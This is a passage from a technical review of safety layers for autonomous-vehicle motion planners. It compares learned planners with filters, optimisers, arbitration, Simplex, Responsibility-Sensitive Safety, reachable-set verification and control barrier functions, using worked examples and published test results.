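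Pini and colleagues kept the collision check in their planner, SafePathNet, but dropped the rule-based substitutes. They objected that a hand-written fallback does not improve with data, so it limits the whole system however good the network becomes. This objection is strongest where overrides are frequent, and in San Francisco the fallback drove about 8% of the time. SafePathNet's network outputs ten trajectories of 4.5 seconds, each with a probability, and also predicts the paths of other road users. The planner compares every trajectory with the most probable path of each road user. It then favours high-probability trajectories and penalizes those with a predicted collision, more heavily if the collision comes early.

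In Pini and colleagues' simulator, SafePathNet had about as many contacts as the rebuilt SafetyNet (44 against 42 per 1,000 miles), with far less discomfort braking (69 against 284) and passiveness (133 against 737). Its results kept improving with more training data when it chose among ten trajectories, but stopped improving at half of the dataset when it took the most probable one. After trials on a private track, Pini and colleagues let SafePathNet drive in Palo Alto without a rule-based planner, but they do not report the mileage or the number of takeovers.

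SafePathNet's ten trajectories all come from the same network, and nothing ensures that one of them avoids a collision. If none does, the planner tends to pick one where the collision comes late, so that a later planning cycle may find a way to avoid it. SafetyNet could at least fall back on an emergency stop that did not depend on the network.

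## Filtering, repairing and arbitrating between proposals

SafetyNet checks a trajectory after the network has produced it. Other designs place the check before the network chooses, inside the search for candidates, in an optimiser that reshapes the trajectory, or between competing planners. The check's position affects how much of the learned behaviour remains after a rejection and what the car can do when no trajectory passes.

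### DriveIRL: filtering before the choice

DriveIRL, the Motional planner that preceded TreeIRL, is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows filtering in its simplest form. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a hand-written generator that usually produces 50 to 150 trajectories. Each follows the route at a constant acceleration, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s². A safety filter removes the dangerous trajectories, and a small network scores the rest.

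The filter assumes that the car follows a candidate for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², with jerk limited to 3.5 m/s³. It also assumes that all other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s² from the start. The candidate passes if the gap to the road user ahead never falls below 1.5 metres. The filter therefore tests whether the car can continue safely after the candidate's first second, and ignores the rest of the candidate. If the planner chooses again within that second, the car always has a safe stop available, as long as the assumptions hold.

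Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, 15 metres behind a van moving at the same speed. Under the assumptions, the van stops after 14.3 metres, so the car has 27.8 metres to stop after subtracting the 1.5-metre margin. A candidate that holds its speed for the first second needs 33.5 metres and fails, while one that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 26.8 metres and passes. Holding speed would pass only if the gap were at least about 21 metres, and in dense city traffic other drivers readily move into a gap that long.

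The filter checks only this gap. It has no rule for red lights and doesn't account for vehicles that may cut in from the next lane. In one of the team's road videos, the planner mishandled a sharp cut-in and the safety driver took over.

The scoring network comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from human driving to a reward that would explain it. If $r(\tau)$ is the network's score for trajectory $\tau$, the maximum-entropy formula gives the probability of choosing the trajectory $\tau^*$ as

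$$P(\tau^*) = \frac{\exp r(\tau^*)}{\sum_{\tau} \exp r(\tau)}$$

where the sum runs over all candidates. Three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Training raises the probability of the candidate closest to what the human drove, using the loss $-(1-P)^2 \log P$, which gives little weight to examples that the network already gets right. On the road, the highest score wins.

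Since the formula only compares candidates with one another, adding 10 to every score changes nothing. If all the candidates are poor, one of them still ranks first, so the scorer can't detect when the whole set is bad.

The filter also matters during training. Phan-Minh and colleagues normally exclude possibly unsafe candidates before choosing the one that the network should learn to prefer. When they left those candidates in, the collision rate over 1,000 simulated scenarios rose from 0.1% to 3.6%. Using the filter while driving made a smaller difference. In 3,000 test scenarios, it reduced collisions with a vehicle ahead from about nine (0.3%) to about three (0.1%) and slightly lowered the comfort and progress scores.

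On the Las Vegas Strip, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles without the filter and for 6.9 of 8.5 miles with it. The filter's effect can't be measured from these runs. The autonomous shares are nearly equal (80% and 81%) and mostly reflect places where the safety driver had to take over by rule, such as construction zones and bus stops. Undesired behaviour caused two takeovers without the filter and none with it, but even at the rate without the filter, a 6.9-mile run would have no such takeovers about one time in five.

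### TreeIRL: searching for better candidates

Tomov and colleagues traced some of DriveIRL's problems to its generator. The generator offers much the same accelerations everywhere, so in most scenes the majority of candidates speed up or brake too much, and filtering may leave no comfortable ones.

TreeIRL uses Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores promising sequences of actions. The simulated car's jerk is set every half second to one of five values between −2 and 2 m/s³, which allows about 150 billion sequences over eight seconds. The search runs 400 iterations and returns 100 trajectories, starting with those from the branches it visited most. This takes about 10 milliseconds on a laptop processor. Using a learned policy to guide the search and simulate the outcomes took over 900 milliseconds, which is too slow for a planner that has to run ten times a second.

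TreeIRL has no filter, but its search subtracts a penalty for predicted collisions. The penalty grows with the square of the speed difference. Most of the 100 candidates avoid collisions because the search soon abandons branches that lead to one. A colliding candidate can still reach the scorer, which would choose it if it were the most humanlike.

In simulation, TreeIRL avoided collisions about as well as filtering did. Tomov and colleagues used nuPlan, a simulator and benchmark built from recorded driving, and selected 134 scenarios in which another car cuts in sharply. DriveIRL collided in 34% of them, DriveIRL with the filter in 16% and TreeIRL in 19%. The last two figures correspond to about 21 and 25 collisions, a difference too small to show which planner collides less often. DriveIRL with the filter stayed within the comfort limits in 75% of the scenarios and TreeIRL in 87%.

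They then tested four planners on the road in Las Vegas with safety drivers. The takeover counts in this table are the miles driven divided by the published miles per event.

| | Tree search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous miles | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Safety takeovers | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
| – behind a vehicle ahead | 2 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
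| – at a cut-in | 0 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| – at a traffic light | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Miles per report of slow driving | none reported | 5.9 | 2.8 | 134.2 |
| Miles per report of discomfort | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.4 |

This is a much better test of the filter than the 2022 runs. Takeovers for following and cut-ins fell from one every 1.7 miles to one every 29. Takeovers at traffic lights, which the filter doesn't cover, fell only from one every 8 miles to one every 13. But the test team reported slow driving twice as often, and discomfort more often.

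TreeIRL did best overall, but by less than Tomov and colleagues suggest. They describe its safety as nearly two orders of magnitude better than DriveIRL's. That is true of takeovers involving a vehicle ahead, but the ratio across all safety takeovers is about 12. The measure is also partly subjective, because safety drivers take over when they feel unsafe. In simulated replays, a substantial number of the takeovers would not have ended in a collision. The planners also differed in their final stage. Both DriveIRL versions used an optimiser called Lab2Car, and the other two planners used a lighter smoother. The team chose the stage that performed better for each type of planner, which is fair but makes it harder to attribute TreeIRL's advantage to its search alone.

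Even the best result is one takeover every 18 miles of lane following.

### Lab2Car: turning a trajectory into limits

A checker that can only accept or reject plans will discard a good plan over one bad detail. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the planner's trajectory as a rough guide and uses an optimiser to compute the final one.

Lab2Car first fits a smooth curve through the sketch. For each future moment, it then sets left and right boundaries and the nearest and farthest points along the curve where the car may be. A road user within 4 metres of the curve pushes a side boundary inwards. One within 2 metres is treated as blocking the way, and the limits keep the car behind it. A more permissive setting, Stay-ahead, lets the car go first if the sketch has it passing first, which preserves a learned decision to merge ahead of someone. The optimiser then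 finds the steering and jerk that best balance comfort and closeness to the sketch within these limits. It solves the problem again at every cycle, a method called model predictive control.

The team tested it on Urban Driver, an open-source planner that learns by imitation, in 1,602 simulated scenarios of 30 seconds each. When the optimiser only followed the sketch, the car averaged 0.057 collisions and 215 metres per scenario. With the Stay-ahead limits, it averaged 0.008 collisions and 136 metres. The shorter distance explains part of the drop in collisions, but collisions per metre still fell by 78%. Excessive acceleration or braking became three and a half times as common.

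Heim and colleagues suspected that the cause was contradictory instructions, such as following a sketch that speeds up while braking for an obstacle. When they dropped the requirement to match the sketch's timing, distance rose to 183 metres and collisions to 0.019. Engineers can thus choose how to balance safety and progress, but no setting in this experiment was best on both.

On a private track, the safety driver took over twice when Lab2Car enforced only the road boundaries, and not at all once it also accounted for other road users. However, Urban Driver often did not start moving again after stopping, and the team kept it off public roads. They deployed a classical path search there instead, and it drove 641 metres around casino entrances without a safety takeover.

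### Mosaic: two planners and a shared checker

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, run two complete planners side by side. FlowDrive\* is a learned planner with some rules added, and PDM-Closed is rule-based. One checker tests both trajectories and rejects any that would cause a collision within two seconds, assuming that other road users keep their present speed and direction. If both pass, the system drives the one with the higher score:

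$$S = S_{\text{coll}}\, S_{\text{road}}\, S_{\text{dir}}\, G \cdot \frac{7 S_{\text{ttc}} + 5 S_{\text{prog}} + 2 S_{\text{comf}}}{14}$$

All terms lie between 0 and 1. The first three cover collisions, staying on the road and driving in the right direction, and $G$ penalises standing still. The fraction averages time to collision, progress and comfort. A zero in any of the first three makes the whole score zero. But $S_{\text{coll}}$ measures how far the outlines overlap, so a predicted graze barely lowers the score. The checker will also miss the graze if it is more than two seconds ahead, at least until a later cycle.

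Mosaic scored 95.56 out of 100 on a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios with replayed traffic, and 94.18 with traffic that reacts. FlowDrive\* alone scored 94.81 and 92.96. The gap was wider on interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenarios, where Mosaic scored 54.10 and FlowDrive\* 44.05. Over 90% of that gain comes from three of the eight scenario types. Two involve medium or high traffic density, where the rule-based planner is much stronger than FlowDrive\*. In the third, the car must get around crashed vehicles. Each planner scored zero on this type alone, but Mosaic scored 29.80 by switching between them. Each type has only ten scenarios, so these figures are rough.

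Mosaic's reduction in collisions comes from its checker rather than from having a second planner. With reactive traffic, Mosaic caused 40 collisions without the checker and 16 with it. Behind the same checker, FlowDrive\* alone caused 15 and PDM-Closed alone caused 17. Each of these two planners caused 25 with its original built-in checks, which worked only below 5 m/s and braked at 4.05 m/s². Mosaic's checks work at any speed and trigger braking at 8 m/s². The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the stricter test from that of the harder braking. Le Large and colleagues inspected Mosaic's remaining 16 collisions and attributed ten to faults in the benchmark, such as scenarios that start with a crash already unavoidable. They attributed four to perception noise and the simple forecast, and two to the benchmark assigning fault to the wrong vehicle.

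A second planner helps the car keep moving. At least one trajectory failed in 0.70% of time steps, but both failed in only 0.12%, so the other planner usually had an acceptable alternative. PDM-Closed failed in 0.45% of steps and FlowDrive\* in 0.37%, which means they failed together about 70 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Some situations are hard for any planner, and a wrong forecast can make the shared checker reject both trajectories. Arbitration can also hurt performance. In 4 of 14 scenario types, Mosaic scored up to 2.4 points below the better planner alone.

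### When every candidate fails

A filter can reject every candidate even when a crash is avoidable, and it then discards the information about which candidate was least bad. For example, DriveIRL's car might be doing 10 m/s when another car cuts in 2 metres ahead at 8 m/s. The filter assumes that the other driver will brake at 3.5 m/s². Even if DriveIRL's car brakes at 5 m/s², the hardest option in the set, the gap shrinks to 0.7 metres, so every candidate fails. The other driver is more likely to keep going at the same speed, in which case the same braking keeps the gap to at least 1.6 metres.

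| Design | What happens if every candidate fails | Reported cost in progress or comfort |
|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL with filter | No response described | Slow driving reported twice as often as without the filter |
| TreeIRL | Cannot happen, because a collision only lowers a candidate's value | Least discomfort of the four planners on the road |
| Lab2Car | The limits may have no solution; no fallback described | 37% less distance with Urban Driver |
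| Mosaic | Brakes in a straight line at 8 m/s², unchecked | Emergency stop in 0.12% of time steps |
| AutoAgent0 | Builds and checks a recovery manoeuvre, and stops if none passes | Comfort score down from 93 to 76 with one planner |

TreeIRL always outputs a trajectory, but it can't guarantee that the trajectory meets any minimum standard. Mosaic's stop is simple and predictable, but it has to skip the check because there is no further fallback, and it can still be the wrong move. A car travelling at 10 m/s needs about 6 metres to stop, and if it brakes in a straight line on a bend with a 20-metre radius, it ends up roughly a metre from the line it was following.

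*AutoAgent0* (2026) adds another step before the stop. If its checker rejects all of the planner's trajectories, a vision-language model (a network that interprets images and text together) picks a manoeuvre from a small library that includes braking, creeping forward, passing an obstacle on one side and reversing. The system tries different distances, speeds and durations for that manoeuvre and checks each version. If none passes, the model gets the reasons for the rejections and can choose again.

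The simulated tests used Fail2Drive, the benchmark of altered scenes mentioned earlier. These are the results for a learned planner called SparseDriveV2, as the researchers added one part at a time:

| Configuration | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With checker and cautious fallback | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With improved perception as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
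| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The checker removed most of the collisions but lowered the success rate, because a car that can only reject proposals and brake often gets stuck. Recovery manoeuvres got it moving again but nearly tripled the collisions compared with the cautious fallback. The choice of manoeuvre also mattered, as picking one at random gave slightly fewer successful routes than the fallback (73% against 74%) and four times as many collisions. In a further comparison on 160 of the routes, a layer that could change the car's speed but not its path cut the success rate from 63.8% to 48.8%.

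The extra perception included detectors trained for pedestrians and static obstacles, so the improvement over the planner alone doesn't come only from checking and recovery. On NavSafe-∞, a more realistic simulator, AutoAgent0 raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6% but reduced comfort, as shown above.

Each recovery decision takes on the order of seconds because the system waits for the vision-language model. That delay may be acceptable when the car has already stopped because its lane is blocked, but a sudden cut-in needs a response before the model can answer.

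## Rules that prove a trajectory safe under stated assumptions

SafetyNet's collision check depends on how accurately it forecasts what other road users will do. Other methods instead assume limits on what road users may do, such as how hard the car ahead can brake, and prove that a trajectory is collision-free if nobody exceeds those limits. DriveIRL's filter used limits of this kind, but only for the gap to the vehicle ahead. These proofs also assume that perception is correct and that the self-driving car brakes as expected. Their advantage is that engineers can write down each assumption and ask how often it will be false.

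### Simplex: handing over while recovery is still possible

Much of this work goes back to Simplex, an architecture that Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Simplex switches between a complex, high-performance controller and a simple, high-assurance one (Crenshaw, 2008). The aim is to use the abilities of the first without giving up the safety of the second.

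Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast program they can't verify and a slow one they can. They run the fast program, which may reorder the items but not change them, and check that the list is in order. If the list is out of order or the program takes too long, they run the slow one, so the final list is correct even if the fast program is faulty.

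There is no such simple test for a correct steering command. Sha's solution is to check whether the verified controller could still recover after the command is carried out. If it could, the system carries out the command, and otherwise the verified controller takes over. His real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one derived from the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle.

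The states from which the verified controller can always recover form the recoverable region. Take a car approaching a stopped lorry, with a verified controller that brakes at a constant rate $b$. If $d$ is the distance to the lorry and $v$ the car's speed, the region contains every state with

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Suppose the car is 15 metres from the lorry, travelling at 10 m/s, and $b$ is 4 m/s². It needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it is inside the region. Every tenth of a second, a faulty network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 m/s². The first command would leave the car 13.99 metres away at 10.2 m/s, needing 13.01 metres to stop, so the system carries it out. The second would leave it 12.96 metres away at 10.4 m/s, needing 13.52 metres. The system rejects that command and brakes, and the car stops about a metre short of the lorry.

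If the system had tested only the car's current state, it would have accepted the second command too, because 13.99 metres is more than 13.01. A tenth of a second later, braking would no longer have been enough, and the car would have hit the lorry at about 2 m/s.

The whole proof therefore depends on the switching condition. The car starts inside the region and every accepted command keeps it there, so at the first rejected command the verified controller takes over from a state it can handle. This argument assumes nothing about how the network works, so it holds even for an untrained network. It does depend on the numbers in the condition. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 17.3 metres to stop from 10.2 m/s, and the switch comes too late. Sha also requires that the unverified software be unable to corrupt the verified software, which must run on time and keep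 working despite faults in the unverified part.

Finding the region takes one line of algebra for a car and a lorry, but is much harder for a system that steers as well as brakes. Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier certificates, functions that prove a system cannot leave a given set of states. Simplex needs this analysis only for the simple controller, which considerably reduces the work. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that a Lyapunov function, a standard proof that a controller is stable, is not easy to find for a learned controller.

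A safety layer that only prevents collisions can miss other faults. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated highway car faulty high-level commands, such as to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. In 108 runs, a Simplex layer detected none of these faults, and the car completed its task 44% of the time, the same as with no layer. A monitor that also checked whether the car could still complete its route raised this to 73%. The Simplex proof is not meant to cover such faults, so an operator who needs the car to finish its trips will have to check for them separately.

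### A safe following distance

The lorry in the example stands still, but in traffic the recoverable region depends on what other drivers do next, so the proof needs a rule about their behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They present it as a mathematical reading of the legal duty to take reasonable care. RSS covers following distance, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and the duty to avoid a crash if the car can do so without causing another.

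The simplest part concerns a car following another in the same lane. The worst case that RSS considers is that the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still speeding up. The rear car then needs a gap of at least

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r \rho + \frac{1}{2} a \rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2 b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2 b_f} \right]_+$$

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
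- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time.
- $a$ is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- $b_r$ is the braking that the rear car guarantees to apply afterwards.
- $b_f$ is the hardest braking that the rule expects from the front car.
- The brackets with a plus sign turn a negative result into zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s when the front car starts braking at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 7.75 metres and reaches 16 m/s before braking, then needs another 32 metres to stop, for a total of 39.75 metres. The front car stops after 14.06 metres, so the required gap is 25.7 metres.

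In RSS, a gap shorter than this is dangerous, and the rear car must make a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than $a$. After that it must brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must stay stopped. The proof is by induction, as with Simplex. A collision can only happen after the gap first becomes too short. At that moment the gap is still just long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision, so the rear car either stops in time or returns to a safe distance, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too short.

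To extend this to several lanes, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a safe sideways distance in the same way. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if both distances are too short, and the proper response then depends on which one was safe last. The car works out its response to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit, so twice as many neighbours means only about twice the computation. RSS never requires a car to speed up to escape someone approaching from behind, because that could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front, and engineers would then have to analyse all the vehicles together.

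The formula assumes that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's hardest braking. If the rear car brakes harder, the two may come closest while both are still moving, and the formula can give too short a gap. Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, corrected a small error in the original derivation, which an engineer at another supplier had spotted. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that the rules were not written in formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences systematically. For following distance, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) answers much of this objection with a proof in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. It also compiles the verified model into code, which engineers can compare with simulated driving to look for counterexamples.

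### What the parameters decide

The proof doesn't supply the numbers. Changing one of them at a time in the example gives these gaps:

| Change from the example | Required gap at 15 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 21.0 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 39.8 m |
| Response time of 1 second | 38.1 m |
| Own braking of 6 m/s² | 15.0 m |

Suppose engineers assume the front car will brake at no more than 6 m/s², but its driver brakes at 8 m/s². A car following at 21 metres that makes only the minimum proper response will obey every rule and still hit the stopped car ahead at about 6 m/s (22 km/h).

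Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming that the car in front can brake harder is safer but makes the driving more defensive. If the assumed braking is unlimited, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They argue that regulators should set the values, with different ones for robots and humans and for wet or icy roads. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumption about other road users that a safety model must make, such as how hard they may brake or accelerate, but it does not set the values.

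The values used in practice vary widely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (Krasowski, Wang and Althoff) uses a similar formula with a reaction time of 0.32 seconds and braking of 11.5 m/s² for both cars. At 15 m/s, the required gap is 4.8 metres, less than a fifth of the distance in the example. So a claim that a car keeps a provably safe distance means little unless it states the values used.

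Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* argues for the breadth of the rules by applying them to 37 types of situation that precede about 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes, according to research by the US road safety agency. This suggests that the rules are relevant to nearly every kind of crash, but it doesn't show how many crashes they would prevent, which depends on the parameters and on how other people drive.

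### Avoiding blame and avoiding crashes

A car boxed in on a motorway cannot ensure that no neighbouring car will hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every crash, and RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause one. Crashes disappear only if everyone follows the rules. The guarantees in *Vision Zero* (2019), Mobileye's later proposal for driver assistance, depend on the same condition.

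The difference is greatest for pedestrians. Suppose a car has a green light at a crossing and somebody is waiting on the pavement. Under RSS, the car can assume that the person will stay there, so it needn't slow down. If the person steps out when the car is too close to stop and it hits them, the car is not responsible under RSS.

With the numbers from the first example, a car doing 15 m/s needs 39.75 metres to stop if it makes the minimum response. If the person steps out 30 metres ahead, the car hits them at nearly 9 m/s. But a car that doesn't speed up during the response time and then brakes at 8 m/s² stops after 21.6 metres. RSS has an extra rule that when someone else has broken the rules, the car must take evasive action if it can do so without breaking its own obligations to others. To decide whether an evasive manoeuvre will work, the car assumes that the other road user will carry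 on as before, so RSS again relies on a forecast when somebody is behaving unpredictably.

*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) argues that a car can't avoid every situation in which others could hit it, and that trying to would be pointless. This is a convincing reason to prove only that the car won't be to blame for a collision. It is a less convincing reason for a fleet to aim only to avoid blame, since a collision the car could have prevented hurts people just as badly when the car wasn't at fault.

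RSS requires care where visibility is limited, typically where a parked car could hide a child. If a child could step out from behind a van 6 metres ahead, a car with a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s² can stop in time only if it is travelling below about 5.2 m/s, or 19 km/h. Even with braking of 8 m/s², the limit is about 24 km/h. A car that took this precaution at every parked van would have to drive very slowly down most residential streets. Engineers can relax the precaution by assuming that a child will not run out at some places or above some speed, but the proof then does not cover cases where a child does.

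### Reachable sets and an escape that is always ready

RSS gives a formula for each type of encounter. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, instead computes all the places that other road users could occupy. For each road user, the layer starts from the measured position and speed, allowing for measurement error, and applies every acceleration and steering input that the assumptions permit. This gives the reachable set, every state that the road user could be in at a given moment. Adding the road user's length and width gives the occupancy set, the area of road that it might cover.

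If $O_{\text{ego}}(t)$ is the area that the car itself may cover at time $t$ and $O_B(t)$ the area that all the others may cover, the trajectory is safe up to the time $t_h$ if

$$O_{\text{ego}}(t) \cap O_B(t) = \emptyset \quad \text{for all } t \in [0, t_h]$$

That is, the two areas never overlap. The car's own area includes some margin because its controller never follows a trajectory perfectly.

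These sets grow quickly. Consider a vehicle moving at 10 m/s that can accelerate or brake at up to 8 m/s², the value that Pek and colleagues use for vehicles, and that will not reverse. This is how far along the lane it could be:

| Time from now | No speed limit | No faster than 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 6.0 to 14.0 m | 6.0 to 13.4 m |
| 2 s | 6.3 to 36.0 m | 6.3 to 28.4 m |
| 3 s | 6.3 to 66.0 m | 6.3 to 43.4 m |

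After three seconds, a single vehicle could be anywhere on a 60-metre stretch, and in dense traffic such stretches soon cover the whole road. Pek and colleagues shrink them by assuming lawful behaviour, meaning that vehicles don't exceed a set speed, reverse in a lane or enter a lane running in the opposite direction. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the layer drops that assumption for them and computes a larger set of positions they could reach. This is a sensible way to handle people who break the law, but it takes effect only after the violation. An escape that the layer verified a moment earlier assumed lawful behaviour and may no longer be safe.

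The other remedy for overcautious driving is to verify only a short piece of the plan. The planner may produce a trajectory of several seconds based on an ordinary forecast. The safety layer takes the first part of that trajectory and adds a fail-safe trajectory that branches off and leads the car to safety. If the combination avoids every area that other road users could lawfully reach, the car may drive the first part. Meanwhile, the layer takes new measurements and looks for a fail-safe trajectory that branches off further along. It usually finds one, because many positions that had seemed possible are ruled out by then. If it doesn't, the car follows the previous fail-safe trajectory.

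In one of the simulated highway scenarios, the car follows another vehicle and plans on the assumption that everyone will keep a constant speed. Its fail-safe trajectory swerves onto the hard shoulder instead of stopping in the lane, whereas SafetyNet's fallbacks all follow the lane.

*Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) requires an escape maneuver to end in an "invariably safe set", a group of states in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as following the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. Otherwise, the car could crash just after the maneuver ends. The set serves the same purpose as the recoverable region in Simplex, but the safety layer has to recompute it as traffic changes.

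All of this has to be computed in every planning cycle, so to save time Pek and colleagues plan the steering and the speed separately, which gives two problems that standard software solves quickly. They also store the last verified escape in a separate memory. If the next computation runs late or the computer fails, the car can still drive that escape, so a delay may slow the trip but doesn't make it unsafe. They add that the layer's prototypes have only a few thousand lines of code, few enough for companies to verify formally, and that engineers can change the planner without certifying it again.

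### Tests with a BMW and reckless planners

Pek tested the method more than a hundred times with a BMW 7-series car, and in simulations built from recorded traffic. The simulations included a left turn at a city intersection, lane changes in dense traffic and pedestrians crossing unexpectedly. Some of the planners were designed to ignore other road users, and others used machine learning. One set of driving tests used randomly generated trajectories. In every scenario, the car executed only trajectories that the layer had verified as safe.

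Random trajectories are a good test of the central claim that safety doesn't depend on the planner. If the layer had relied on the planner to behave sensibly anywhere, they would probably have exposed it. The driving tests provide less evidence about real traffic, because the vehicles and pedestrians that the BMW had to avoid were simulated, so no real driver could break an assumption. The tests are useful as a check on the software that implements the proven method, but without the proof, a hundred successes would be weak evidence of safety. A layer with a 2% chance of failing each test would still pass a hundred in a row about 13% of the time.

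Pek also reports that the layer did not make the car overly conservative in tests with recorded traffic, and that people who tried it with an adaptive cruise control system felt safer and more comfortable. However, recorded traffic is a somewhat lenient test of whether the car is too cautious, because the recorded drivers don't respond to it by moving into the gaps it leaves.

### Control barrier functions

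Simplex leaves the network alone until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function limits the network's commands gradually as danger approaches. Engineers first write a function $h$ that measures the safety margin, positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge. They then require that at every moment

$$\dot{h} \ge -\gamma h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. With $\gamma = 1$ per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by at most 10 metres per second and a margin of 1 metre by at most 1. A car that starts with a positive margin therefore never reaches a negative one.

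For the car approaching a stopped lorry, the margin is the distance left over after braking:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Since $d$ shrinks at the rate $v$, and $v$ changes at the rate of the car's acceleration $u$, the margin changes at the rate $-v - vu/b$. Putting this into the inequality and solving for $u$ gives

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

This is a plain upper limit on acceleration. For a car at 10 m/s that can brake at 4 m/s², it works out as follows:

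| Distance to the lorry | Margin | Limit with $\gamma = 1$ | Limit with $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5 m | 10 m | 0 m/s² | +8 m/s² |
| 17.5 m | 5 m | −2 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 14.5 m | 2 m | −3.2 m/s² | −1.6 m/s² |
| 12.5 m | 0 m | −4 m/s² | −4 m/s² |

At zero margin, the limit is full braking for any $\gamma$. A small $\gamma$ makes the car slow down early and gently, while a large one restricts the network less at first but requires harder braking near the end. The layer changes a command only as much as needed to meet the limit. With $\gamma = 1$ and 17.5 metres to go, it changes a request to accelerate at 1 m/s² into braking at 2 m/s², but leaves a request to brake at 3 m/s² unchanged.

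Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, built a layer of this kind for highway driving. It has separate functions for the vehicles ahead and behind, the lane boundaries and the speed limit. At each step, an optimiser finds the steering and acceleration closest to the network's output that satisfy the constraints from all these functions. Sometimes no command satisfies them all, typically because another vehicle has cut in illegally. For example, a car at 10 m/s might suddenly have a stationary obstacle 10.5 metres ahead, 2 metres less than it needs to stop. When the safety margin is negative, as it is here, Wang's default setting tries to restore it within one time step of 0.04 seconds, which would take braking of 24 m/s². His layer therefore relaxes the constraint until ordinary full braking satisfies it, and the car hits the obstacle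 at 4 m/s. The layer still produces a sensible command after this relaxation, but the safety proof no longer applies.

Wang's safe distance is also very short because, to simplify the formula, he assumes that cars react instantly and brake equally well. Under these assumptions, two cars at the same speed need no gap. That may be adequate in a simulator that updates 25 times a second, but on a road, cars with no gap between them could collide if there were any delay or difference in braking. Wang also says that his limit on how fast another vehicle can move sideways is not formally correct, though he uses it only for vehicles that merge illegally.

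### Training a planner behind a proof

Wang studied how a proof-based layer affects a planner trained with it. He trained reinforcement-learning planners on highway traffic recorded by drones in Germany and tested them on about 900 scenarios of up to 40 seconds. One version received a penalty whenever the layer corrected it.

| Planner | Layer during the test | Collisions | Reached its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
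| Trained without the layer | Off | 3.07% | 83.4% |
| Trained with the layer | On | 0% | 93.2% |
| Trained with the layer | Off | 29.27% | 47.7% |
| Trained with the layer and the penalty | On | 0% | 88.1% |
| Trained with the layer and the penalty | Off | 4.33% | 90.0% |

With the layer, the car had no collisions and reached its goal more often, so the layer did not appear to make it too cautious in this test. In a simulator whose traffic reacts to the car, however, the planner without a layer reached its goal in 88.0% of scenarios, compared with 68.8% for the planner trained with a layer and 82.4% for the one trained with a layer and the penalty. Neither protected planner had a collision in either test. With no collisions in 900 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 300, which is too high for a driverless car.

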